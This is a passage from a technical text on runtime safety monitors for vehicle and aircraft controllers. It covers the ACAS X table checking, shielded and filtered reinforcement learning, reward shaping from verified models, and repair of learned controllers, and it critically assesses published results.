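### Do the guarantees apply most of the time?

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, because both monitors are usually satisfied. This is true of every driver on Rect and Turns. PD1, which had the lowest error rates overall, satisfied the plant monitor in about 92% of cycles on Rect and 96% on Turns.

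The claim is false on Clover for all three PD controllers. The plant monitor was satisfied in only 34% of cycles, and the guarantee applied in at most that many, because it does not resume by itself after a plant violation. PD1's plant violation rate averages 26% when each course counts equally, so the claim can be defended as an average. But Clover is the fast course, where a mistake would do the most damage.

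The high rate comes from tracking error. At 29.5 m/s, a heading error of two degrees moves the car a metre sideways in about one second, which uses up the whole tolerance. At 4 m/s, the same error takes seven seconds to do so, which gives the controller more time to correct it.

The three Clover rows also provide little more information than one would, because all three PD controllers have the same average speed and practically the same violation rates. This suggests that something other than the speed setting probably limited the car's speed.

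It is also unclear how the system responded to the violations. Bohrer and colleagues write that the car brakes and then returns to normal control, but a car that brakes fully in two thirds of its cycles would have to accelerate about twice as hard as it brakes to average 106 km/h. It seems more likely that the program recorded many of these violations without braking.

There were no safety violations on any course, but this result is less informative where tracking errors are large. A car that passes 1.5 metres to the side of the waypoint is outside the tolerance, so it satisfies the safety theorem at any speed.

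### Speed against compliance

On the two slower courses, the PD controller PD3 drives faster than PD1 but has a higher plant violation rate. On Rect, PD3 is twice as fast, and the plant violation rate rises from 8.23% to 14%. On Turns, PD3 is only 19% faster, but the plant violation rate almost triples, from 3.95% to 11%, and controller violations rise from 1.0% to 4.7%. An engineer would probably accept this tradeoff on Rect but not on Turns.

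A slower controller can still violate the plant monitor more often. The bang-bang controller is slower than PD1 on both courses, yet it has more than four times as many plant violations because its rough steering makes the car deviate from smooth arcs. Here the engineer can improve both speed and compliance by changing the steering. On Rect, PD3 is also both faster and more compliant than the human drivers. On Turns, the human drivers are twice as fast as PD3 but have about twice its plant violation rate, so neither is clearly better.

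These comparisons also show that the developer can partly control the rate of plant violations. The simulated car and the verified model were the same for every driver, but the rate on Rect varied from 8% to 41%.

Another way to make compliance easier is to change the response to a violation. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) presents a monitor that checks short-term and long-term safety separately. The car may temporarily lose long-term safety as long as it stays safe in the short term, while a fallback that plans ahead steers it back to long-term safety. In a racing simulator, this kept a car with a learned controller clear of obstacles and the edge of the track.

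### Checking an aircraft system's table

If a controller is a lookup table, the developer can check its entries without simulating any journeys. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed such a controller, ACAS X, to prevent mid-air collisions. It gives pilots vertical advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". An optimisation program computed the table by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

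In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared this table with a verified envelope. They define a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each advisory, they worked out where the other aircraft, the intruder, can be without risk of a collision. For example, if a pilot obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", there is a lowest path the aircraft can take. An intruder that stays far enough below or to the side of this path is safe, because every other permitted path is higher.

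They wrote this condition in two ways. The first covers all future times and is easier to use in a safety proof. The second contains only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. They proved the two equivalent, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this case to show how a safety proof carries over from one version of a model to another. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and presents a method that generates the arithmetic version automatically.

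The table has 648,591,384,375 entries. Jeannin and colleagues call an entry a counterexample if its advisory fails the check but another would pass. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the entries, when they assumed that pilots react after three seconds.

In one of them, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table tells the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the two aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X developers began improving the estimate.

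The other 97.7% of entries are not all safe, because they include states in which no advisory passes the check. The percentage also depends on which states one counts. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked only the roughly 196 billion states with no previous advisory and found 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples, or almost 8%.

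Many of these counterexamples turned out to be harmless. When the team ran them as test encounters in the full system, ACAS X often resolved them by issuing a second advisory. Jeannin and colleagues therefore relaxed the envelope so that an advisory passes if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

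The remaining ones are more serious because later advisories may come too late. In one example, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and both are descending. The table's advisory is to maintain the current descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The fastest descent available in ACAS X is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to avoid a collision. An immediate advisory to climb would have prevented it.

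The 2016 check ran for about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. Jeannin and colleagues still describe it as a thorough test rather than a verification, because when ACAS X interpolates between the entries, it can issue an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring entry. They also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

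The ACAS X team had independently found a fault like the "do not climb" one by running simulations. Checking the table against a verified envelope, however, covers every entry, including combinations that no simulated flight reaches.

### Measuring progress

A controller that brakes in every cycle never violates the controller monitor, and the liveness theorem doesn't rule this out. Developers should therefore report every violation rate together with whether the controller finished the course and how fast.

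Measuring violations per cycle also makes slower drivers look better. On Rect, PD1 violates the plant monitor in 8.23% of cycles and PD3 in 14%. But PD3 covers the same distance in half the time, so if these percentages are shares of time, PD3 spends 1.11 seconds in violation per 100 metres and PD1 spends 1.30. On Turns, PD1 is better by both measures. The figure per 100 metres is more relevant for a vehicle that has to make a particular journey.

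Sometimes the number of violations falls because the situation has become worse. In the second ACAS X comparison, Jeannin and colleagues varied how long the pilot takes to respond. Under the mildest assumption about how the pilot might accelerate before responding, increasing the delay from zero to five seconds reduced the counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but the number of states in which no advisory passes the check rose from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion. The counterexamples fell because a state counts as one only if a better advisory exists, and there are fewer good options when the pilot responds slowly.

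The violation rate is similarly misleading for the train log, where the bad decision is the only violation. A controller that makes one such mistake per journey will have a very low rate. The developer should therefore also count the cycles in which the invariant is false and check the worst margin, because a single decision that is 5 metres short matters more than ten that are a centimetre short.

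Two versions of a controller can be compared only if the tolerance ε is the same for both. Increasing ε from 1 to 2 metres would probably reduce the plant violations on Clover even if the car drove exactly as before.

Test results also depend on whether the fallback is active. If it is, the log shows how the finished system will behave, but each intervention changes what happens next and may hide the controller's later mistakes. In simulation, the developer can safely switch the fallback off and see what the controller does on its own. It makes sense to run both tests and to leave a few courses out of tuning. Otherwise, an engineer who adjusts a threshold after every violation may end up with a controller that complies only on the courses used for tuning.

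## Training a learned controller with the monitor in the loop

An engineer who finds a mistake in the violation log can fix some controllers by changing a threshold, but a neural network consists of thousands or millions of numbers without individual meaning, so it has to be corrected by training. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount factor γ of 0.99, each cycle of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. Q-learning, a simple method, estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state, and the policy favors the action with the highest estimate.

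Learning this way requires mistakes, because a train controller starts by picking accelerations almost at random and overruns many stopping points before it learns to brake in time. The controller monitor can help at four points. Suppose the train from the earlier sections is moving at 10 m/s with 65 metres left, and can brake at 1 m/s², coast, or accelerate at 1 m/s². If it coasts until its next decision and then brakes, it needs 60 metres to stop, so the monitor allows coasting. If it accelerates instead, it needs 71 metres, so the monitor rejects accelerating.

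| Use of the monitor | What happens at 65 metres |
|---|---|
| offer only allowed actions | the learner chooses between braking and coasting |
| replace disallowed actions | the learner may propose accelerating, but the train then brakes |
| penalise violations | the train accelerates and the learner loses points |
| reward the margin | the learner earns points for the distance an action leaves to spare |

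Offering safe actions and replacing unsafe ones are both forms of shielding, which keeps the train safe while the controller learns. Penalties and margin rewards only change what the controller learns, so the simulated train still overruns during training.

### Shielding before and after the choice

To offer only allowed actions, the shield has to find all of them, which is easy if there are few actions to check. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual form of the model, in which every action has its own guard. The shield evaluates each guard and offers the actions that pass. If the learner can pick any acceleration, the allowed actions form a range, and the shield has to calculate where it ends. In one of the train models by Feng and colleagues, the range is from −1 to about 0.47 m/s².

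A shield that acts after the choice only has to check one proposal, but it needs a replacement action when it rejects that proposal. VeriPhy uses the fallback. A shield can also use the allowed action closest to the proposal, which for the train would be 0.47 m/s² instead of full braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated drifting car. The learner proposes how sharply the car should turn, and at every time step a safety filter searches for a similar curvature that keeps the car within the track.

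If the controller ranks its options, a shield can also use the ranking to replace a disallowed action. For example, a train's network might score accelerating at 0.6, coasting at 0.3 and braking at 0.1. If only accelerating is disallowed, the shield can choose coasting, the next-highest option, instead of falling back to braking.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares these two rules on a network that drives a simulated car on a highway. Both rules used the same monitor, derived from a dL proof, and each was tested in 1,000 runs. In every run the car ahead braked hard, and the simulated car started in a state from which it could still avoid a crash. Without a monitor, the network crashed in 996 runs, because cars in its training simulator had rarely braked hard. With the monitor, it never crashed and its average reward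 rose from 5.44 to 16.47 under both rules, although the car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps under one rule and never under the other.

### Justified speculative control

That network met the monitor only after training. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use the monitors from the first training step, in a method they call justified speculative control. Each cycle goes as follows:

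1. The model monitor checks whether the last motion fits the model.
2. If it does, the learner chooses among the actions that satisfy the controller monitor.
3. If it does not, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer applies.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its policy.

An action u is therefore available in state s if

```
ctrlMon(s, u)  ∨  ¬modelMon(previous cycle)
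```

The right half is the "speculative" part, which matters only when the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always behaves as the model predicts, every state the system reaches during training is safe. The proof is essentially the induction from the section on guarantees, with the learner in place of the untrusted controller, so it covers any learning algorithm, even the random choices it makes at the start of training.

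Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a car that follows another car. The rear car can make the gap grow faster, make it shrink faster, or keep the relative speed constant. They trained a policy with Q-learning, then ran it from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Training steps | Method | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | with monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
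| 1,000 | ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The absence of crashes agrees with the theorem, but the evidence about learning is much weaker. Fulton and Platzer write that their method produces "significantly fewer fall-behind states", yet their numbers show more than five times as many. They are right that it follows well more often, though only from 3.7% of the starting states, compared with 0.6% for ordinary Q-learning. Neither learner really learned the task, and ordinary Q-learning still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps.

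The model lets the car widen the gap in any state, so the monitor never stops it from falling behind, and only the reward can train it to keep up. It is unclear whether the monitors stayed on during the final test. If they did, the zeros in the table follow from the proof and are not evidence of what the policy learned.

Prebet and colleagues found that their simulator differed from their model so often that the rule in step 1 would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the rule with a check of whether the current state satisfies the invariant.

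### Turning the verified model into a reward

A monitor normally returns only true or false, which is too little for a learner that needs to know whether it missed the limit by a centimetre or by 6 metres. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the formula into a number with a few rules:

| Part of the formula | Number |
|---|---|
| `f ≥ 0` | f |
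| `P ∧ Q` | the smaller of the two numbers |
| `P ∨ Q` | the larger of the two numbers |
| `f = 0` | −\|f\| |

A positive result means the action satisfies the monitor, and a negative one means it doesn't. Qian and Mitsch leave out equations that hold, because each would contribute a zero that hides all the larger numbers it is combined with.

In the train example, coasting at 65 metres leaves a margin of 5 metres. The same branch of the monitor also requires the acceleration to be between −1 and 1 m/s² and the speed to be at least zero. Coasting satisfies the two acceleration limits by 1 each and the speed condition by 10. The result is the smallest of these four margins, which is 1, so the distance doesn't affect it. The rules compare metres with metres per second squared, so Qian and Mitsch let the developer scale each part separately. If the developer multiplies the acceleration terms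 by ten, the margins become 10, 10, 10 and 5, and the result is the distance margin of 5 metres.

Suppose the developer uses only this distance margin and gives one point per metre travelled. The table shows the reward for one cycle under three schemes.

| Action | Metres travelled | Margin (m) | Penalty of 0.05 per missing metre | Penalty of 1 per missing metre | 1 point per metre of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
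| accelerate | 10.5 | −6 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| coast | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| brake fully | 9.5 | 15 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 24.5 |

With the small penalty, accelerating still earns the highest reward, so the controller learns to let the train overrun. The larger penalty makes coasting the best choice. If every metre of margin earns a point, the train brakes unnecessarily.

Reducing the weight on the margin does not solve this. Suppose the train stands 65 metres before its stopping point and each metre of margin earns only 0.1 points per cycle. Moving one metre forward earns 1 point once. It also reduces the margin by a metre in every later cycle, and with a discount factor of 0.99 these losses of 0.1 add up to about 10 points. The controller therefore learns to keep the train still. Moving increases the total reward only if the weight is below about 0.01.

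Qian and Mitsch avoid this in two ways. Their basic scheme ignores the margin when the monitor is satisfied and subtracts points only for violations. The other scheme, potential-based shaping, rewards the change in the margin instead of its size:

```
extra reward  =  γ · (margin now)  −  (margin one cycle earlier)
```

The train then loses 0.1 points once for each metre it moves forward and earns nothing extra for standing still. This kind of extra reward can make learning faster, but it doesn't change which policy is best, so it cannot make the train safe if the original reward favours overrunning.

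Scaling can also reduce a penalty it is meant to increase. One of the proposed functions cubes violations to penalize them more heavily. A shortfall of 6 metres then gets a penalty of 216, but a shortfall of half a metre gets only 0.125. The same half metre would get a penalty of 125,000 if it were measured in centimetres.

Qian and Mitsch used a model of a train protection system to train a simulated road vehicle on a road with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. The standard reward for this task penalises slow driving, energy use, jerky driving and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty with one derived from the monitor, and training settled after 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the standard version. However, they gave the standard version a learning rate ten times as high, so it isn't clear that the monitor caused the difference.

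The vehicle trained with the standard penalty still scored best under the standard reward. The vehicles trained with the monitor stayed further below the limit, but some still drove too fast when the next limit was lower than the current one. In another version, Qian and Mitsch rewarded the vehicle for reaching the posted limit at the end of each stretch. With extra weight on speed, this vehicle entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. A reward derived from a proof clearly influences behaviour but doesn't carry over the proof's guarantee, so Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield.

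### Does a shield harm the learning?

Many researchers expect a shield to have drawbacks. If a policy doesn't account for the filter, it may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the system switches abruptly back and forth between the policy and the fallback. A filter can also be too strict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one version of a learned filter kept a pole-balancing cart safe but restricted it more than necessary, and performance fell. Qian and Mitsch add that using a shield during training can make the controller less safe in operation unless it also learns to return to safe states.

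Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that the loss of performance is avoidable. Let Ω be the largest set of safe states in which some policy can keep the system forever. They call an action safe if every state it may lead to lies in Ω. A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and has two properties:

```
φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a
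φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe
```

They assume that training always starts in Ω, that the rewards are bounded, and that the plant, the rewards and the filter don't change. Their theorem then has three parts:

- The system never leaves Ω during training, whatever the learner proposes.
- A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter.
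- If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered system, then the policy and the filter together come within ε of the best policy that is always safe.

The proof of the last part compares two learners. One may propose anything but has a filter, and the other may only choose safe actions. If V is the best return achievable from each state, the two learners face these problems:

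```
with the filter:     largest  r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ·E[V(next state)]  over all a
safe actions only:   largest  r(s, a) + γ·E[V(next state)]       over all safe a
```

Here r is the reward and E is the expected value over random outcomes. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, so the filtered learner can't do better than the other learner. It can't do worse either, because it can propose any safe action, which the filter leaves unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal in every state. Since γ is less than 1, the resulting equation for V has only one solution, so both learners can achieve the same return.

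The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. If a train could save time by running past e, the filter would still prevent it from doing so, and the trip would take longer. The theorem also concerns the long run and gives no rate of learning. Its convergence guarantee depends on the learning algorithm's own guarantee, which is often missing for large neural networks.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small car had to reach a goal between pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. They trained one filter that used a learned estimate of whether a state is safe, and another that simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. In five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter prevented every collision, and the estimate-based one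 had fewer collisions than either of two unfiltered methods. Both filters achieved at least as high a return as the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter reached a clearly higher return sooner, probably because the learner spent less time driving into the wall.

These results support the claim that a good filter need not hurt, but they don't test the theorem directly, since neither filter is perfect. The collision counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which took at most 150,000 steps in the comparison. They exclude the two million steps needed to train the policy behind the filters. A monitor from a dL proof doesn't require that earlier training, but someone has to write the model.

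### The price of a simple model

A monitor built from a simple model usually rejects some safe actions. The proof still works if we replace "safe" with "allowed by the monitor" throughout, provided the monitor always allows the fallback. In the long run, the learner then finds the best policy inside the control envelope. The performance lost to filtering is the difference in performance between that policy and the best safe one.

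If V is 2 m/s and T is half a second, the original test d ≥ T·V forbids the corridor robot from moving when it is less than one metre from the wall. Suppose the task is to park 10 centimetres from the wall. It would be sensible to approach slowly, but the test doesn't allow that. The best policy it does allow is to stop exactly one metre away and then drive towards the wall at 1.8 m/s for one cycle. With the more permissive test from the section on models, the learner could find the slow approach instead.

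Cautious values in the model have a similar effect. If the train's brakes always achieve 1.2 m/s² but the model assumes 1, coasting at 10 m/s needs about 52 metres, but the monitor requires 60. If the brakes might sometimes achieve only 1, the 60 metres are necessary, because an action is safe only if every possible outcome is safe. Even an envelope that is optimal for its model, like six of the eight that CESAR found, separates safe actions from unsafe ones perfectly only if the plant behaves exactly like the model.

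Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured the price on a small problem. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward is highest two units away. This puts safety and reward in direct conflict. They trained the same algorithm through different filters:

| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| exact | −219.40 | 100% |
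| simplified model, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| simplified model, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |
| learned together with the policy | −220.64 | 100% |

Training through the exact filter came very close to the best possible safe return of −219.37, as expected from the theorem. The simplified filter lowered the return by about 10% in its cautious setting. In its permissive setting, it failed completely because its model omits the limit on acceleration. The corridor robot's model also omits this limit.

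If the envelope is too small, the developer can relax the model and redo the proof. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) makes this part of training. Its method, REVEL, updates the monitor and the shield as the policy improves, and calls a formal verifier each time to keep exploration safe. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed filter, so it doesn't cover this method.

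### Learning to work with the filter

Two robotics studies from autumn 2026 show why the policy should be trained with the filter on. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated four-legged robots race for each other's touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They trained a filter first, then trained the policies with it switched on. For comparison, they trained policies with four other methods, including a simple penalty for accidents, and tested each with and without the same filter added after training.

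| Training method | Filter during training | Filter in the game | Games won | Games without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filtered training | yes | yes | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| penalty for accidents | no | no | 52.8% | 75.9% |
| penalty for accidents | no | yes | 53.5% | 89.2% |

Adding the filter after training made the penalty-trained robot almost as safe as the other one, but hardly helped it win. In a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of robots whose training runs had ended at every accident from 68.1% to 46.0%, and they had just as many accidents.

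Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly overrides it, whereas a policy trained with the filter learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often the filter intervened. Their filter is also a learned approximation, and the best robot still had an accident in one game out of ten.

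Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the car-circling task. A policy trained through the filter achieved a return of 19.2 and was safe in every run, while one trained without it achieved 9.0 and was safe in 98.4% of runs, even though the filter was active in both tests. In a simulation of a humanoid robot walking near people, a policy trained through the filter was safe in 99.95% of runs and achieved 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy.

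A monitor added after training still works well when its fallback is also a reasonable way to do the task. This was true of the highway car, whose reward tripled when Prebet and colleagues added a monitor to the trained network. The network crashed almost every time without the monitor, and braking was all the car needed in most situations.

### Taking the filter away

The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't justify removing the filter after training, even if the controller seems to have learned to act safely or the final hardware has no room for the filter. Oh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all keep the filter on, and none of them reports a test in which a policy trains with a filter and then runs without it.

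Suppose the train can only accelerate or brake, and the filter replaces disallowed actions with braking. At 10 m/s with 65 metres left, the train brakes whichever action the learner proposes. Both proposals earn the same reward, so their estimated values approach the same number however long training lasts, and a tiny error determines which looks better. This is harmless while the filter is on, but without it the train may accelerate, and then even full braking can't stop it in time.

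A filter that offers the learner only allowed actions causes a different problem. If the filter blocks accelerating in some state, the learner never tries it there, so its estimate of that action's value stays at the initial value, often zero. If all rewards are negative, for example because the learner loses a point for every second of delay, zero is higher than its estimates for the actions it has tried. The learner will then prefer to accelerate in that state if the filter is removed.

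A small penalty for each override breaks the tie. For example, if the controller loses one point whenever the filter overrides its proposal to accelerate, braking becomes the better proposal. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't reduce the best possible return, because any policy that triggers overrides can be replaced by one that proposes the filter's substitute actions itself and moves the train identically without being penalized. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier drone study that combined filtering, penalties and safe resets during training, and virtually eliminated safety violations.

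Even then, the learner has only practised in states that the filter let it reach, so it hasn't learned to recover if it later leaves them. Prebet and colleagues trained a second highway network without a filter. They started 80% of the runs in states that satisfy the invariant and gave the other cars a 15% chance of an emergency stop in every control round. This network didn't crash in 1,000 braking tests without a monitor. A formal search still found situations in which it crashes, so good training doesn't replace the monitor or a proof about the network itself.

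| Setup | Accidents in training | Final performance | Monitor violations by the trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalty or margin reward, no filter | yes | depends on the scaling | reduced but not excluded, and the system carries out the disallowed action |
| filter added after training | yes | often poor, good if the fallback suits the task | probably frequent, but the filter catches them |
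| filter in training and in use | none if the model is right | the best policy inside the envelope, in the long run | not discouraged by the reward, but the filter catches them |
| the same with a penalty for overrides | none if the model is right | the same in the long run | probably rare, and the filter catches them |
| filter in training only | none if the model is right | unknown | unknown, and the system carries out the disallowed action |

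The last column contains no percentages because these studies report accidents and returns, not the share of cycles in which the filter rejected a proposal. Developers have to measure that share themselves by logging the controller's proposals. Logging only the actions the system carried out isn't enough, because those actions have already passed through the filter and would look safe even if the controller proposed full acceleration in every cycle.

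## Correcting a trained controller and proving that it complies

A trained controller can still propose actions that the monitor rejects. The fallback keeps the system safe, but on a train the passengers will feel the abrupt braking. Suppose the train from the earlier sections moves at 10 m/s with 58 metres left, and its controller keeps proposing to coast. Coasting at that speed needs 60 metres, so the fallback brakes fully for two seconds. The train then has 40 metres left at 8 m/s, just enough to coast for one second. After that, the fallback brakes fully until the train stops. A better controller would have braked at about 0.86 m/s² almost the whole way.

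Interventions can also take too long to compute. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a neural network drives a simulated car, and a safety controller takes over if the network's action would leave no safe way to continue. The network takes 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, and the safety controller takes 0.39 seconds. The car needs a new action every 0.03 seconds, so on a real road this safety controller would be 13 times too slow.

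Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the performance lost to interventions, and this bound can grow with the square of the run's length. The actual loss can grow at most linearly, because in their setup each step has a cost of at most 1 and a run without interventions has the same cost as before. The average extra cost is therefore at most the probability of an intervention during the run times the number of steps.

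### Repair from run-time records

The simplest repair is to record runs in which the safety controller intervenes, train the network to reproduce the recorded actions, and repeat until the interventions stop. The network then also learns the safety controller's abrupt manoeuvres. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a safe policy π that differs as little as possible from the original policy π₀:

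```
minimise    the average of ‖π(x) − π₀(x)‖²  over the states x that π visits
subject to  safe(x, π(x)) = π(x)  in every state x
```

Here safe(x, u) is the action the safety controller carries out when the network proposes u, so the second line means that the safety controller never has to override the network.

This is hard to solve directly because training changes the network's parameters, while safety depends on the states the car passes through. Zhou and colleagues start with safe runs from the simple repair and adjust those runs before they adjust the network. They look for small changes δx to the states and δu to the actions that bring the actions closer to those of the original policy:

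```
δx(t+1)  =  F·δx(t) + G·δu(t)      the changed run still follows the physics
φ(x(t) + δx(t))  ≤  0              the changed run is still safe
```

F and G describe how the next state responds to small changes in the current state and action, and φ is positive in unsafe states. The network then trains on the changed runs. If it needs interventions again, the simple repair removes them, and the procedure repeats until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

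In one test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill and reach the top below a speed limit. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but exceeded the limit. With the simple repair it took 89.3 steps, and with the minimal repair it took 84.9 and needed no interventions.

In the other test, a car drives through a roundabout at 8 m/s and hits a patch of ice. It has to return to its lane within five seconds.

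| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| minimal repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The original policy leaves the lane and doesn't come back. The safety controller brings the car back but slows it almost to walking pace. The minimal repair avoids both problems. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the policy from the simple repair still steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. The minimally repaired policy stayed in the middle of the lane.

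Neither repair proves anything about states the car did not visit, so the guard has to stay on. The simple repair stops after one batch of runs without interventions (20 runs on the hill, 10 in the roundabout). Even if the runs are independent, 20 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with interventions in up to 14% of runs, and 10 with interventions in up to 26%.

A developer with a ModelPlex monitor could build similar training data from the violation log, using the closest allowed action as the correction instead of the fallback's action.

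### Repairing a controller together with its certificate

Some learned controllers come with a safety certificate, a second neural network that is supposed to act as a barrier function. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, repair both networks without knowing the physics of the system. A correct certificate C meets three conditions:

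- C ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- C < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever C ≥ 0, its rate of change plus C is at least zero, so C cannot become negative.

The monitor estimates the rate of change from two successive readings. It flags states that are unsafe or where one of the conditions appears to fail, and both networks then train on the flagged states. A condition can fail well before an accident, so the new training data can include the decisions that led to the accident. A second version of the monitor also estimates how soon a failure might occur and can flag states in advance.

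Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. The repair increased the time the drone spent outside the unsafe set from 93.99% to 99.13%. In a two-minute run, that reduces the unsafe time from about seven seconds to one. Retraining only on the unsafe states achieved 96.61%. The third condition held 45% of the time before the repair and 91% afterwards.

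The repaired certificate is still wrong, though. C was nonnegative 100% of the time, but it should have been negative in unsafe states, where the drone spent 0.87% of the time. Yu and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee, and they recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

### Repair guided by a verifier

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, start from a failed proof instead of a failed run. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and always choose the same action within a cell. They use a type of learned controller that compiles into a digital circuit, so a repair can change single cells and leave the rest exactly as it was. It proceeds as follows:

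1. The verifier computes, cycle by cycle, all states that the system might reach from the starting states.
2. If some of these states lead to an unsafe one, ReachECO looks for another action there that avoids it.
3. If no action helps, ReachECO goes back one cycle and looks for an action that stays safe for one cycle longer.
4. A solver picks one action per cell so that all the corrections fit together, preferring actions close to the original ones.
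5. The verifier resumes from the earliest cycle that the changes affect.

The third step is needed because the bad decision may come long before the accident, as with the train that overran its stopping point nine seconds after coasting too long. If the verifier stops finding new states, the repaired controller is safe for any number of cycles.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and that every controller it certifies is safe for the certified number of cycles. If the solver has enough time, ReachECO ends without a repair only when the actions it searches contain no repair that is suitable under the verifier's approximations.

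Five controllers trained to follow another car crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs before repair. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them for an unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, partly because each collision subtracts 2,000 points.

A known invariant makes the repair much faster. For starting distances up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average when it was told only which states were collisions and didn't learn from which other states a collision was unavoidable. With the exact braking condition, it took 3 seconds, because it could detect a bad decision immediately. A developer who has already proved a dL model safe has such a condition.

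For distances up to 100 metres, the repair with this condition took 2 seconds and changed the action in 8% of states. Two other methods, which alternated between verification and retraining, also obtained a certificate. One took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states. The other took about half an hour and changed it in 48%, but it worked on an ordinary neural network, so its time isn't directly comparable.

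In another task, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three cycles. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the changed cells. The repair may have removed rare accidents there, or the verifier may have flagged collisions that could not happen.

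The main limitation is size. All three test systems have at most four state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the bad decision was made many cycles earlier.

### The monitor as the network's specification

For an ordinary neural network, a developer can try to prove before deployment that it never violates the controller monitor. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the monitor formula into a specification for the network. If g(x) is the action the network chooses in state x, the specification is

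```
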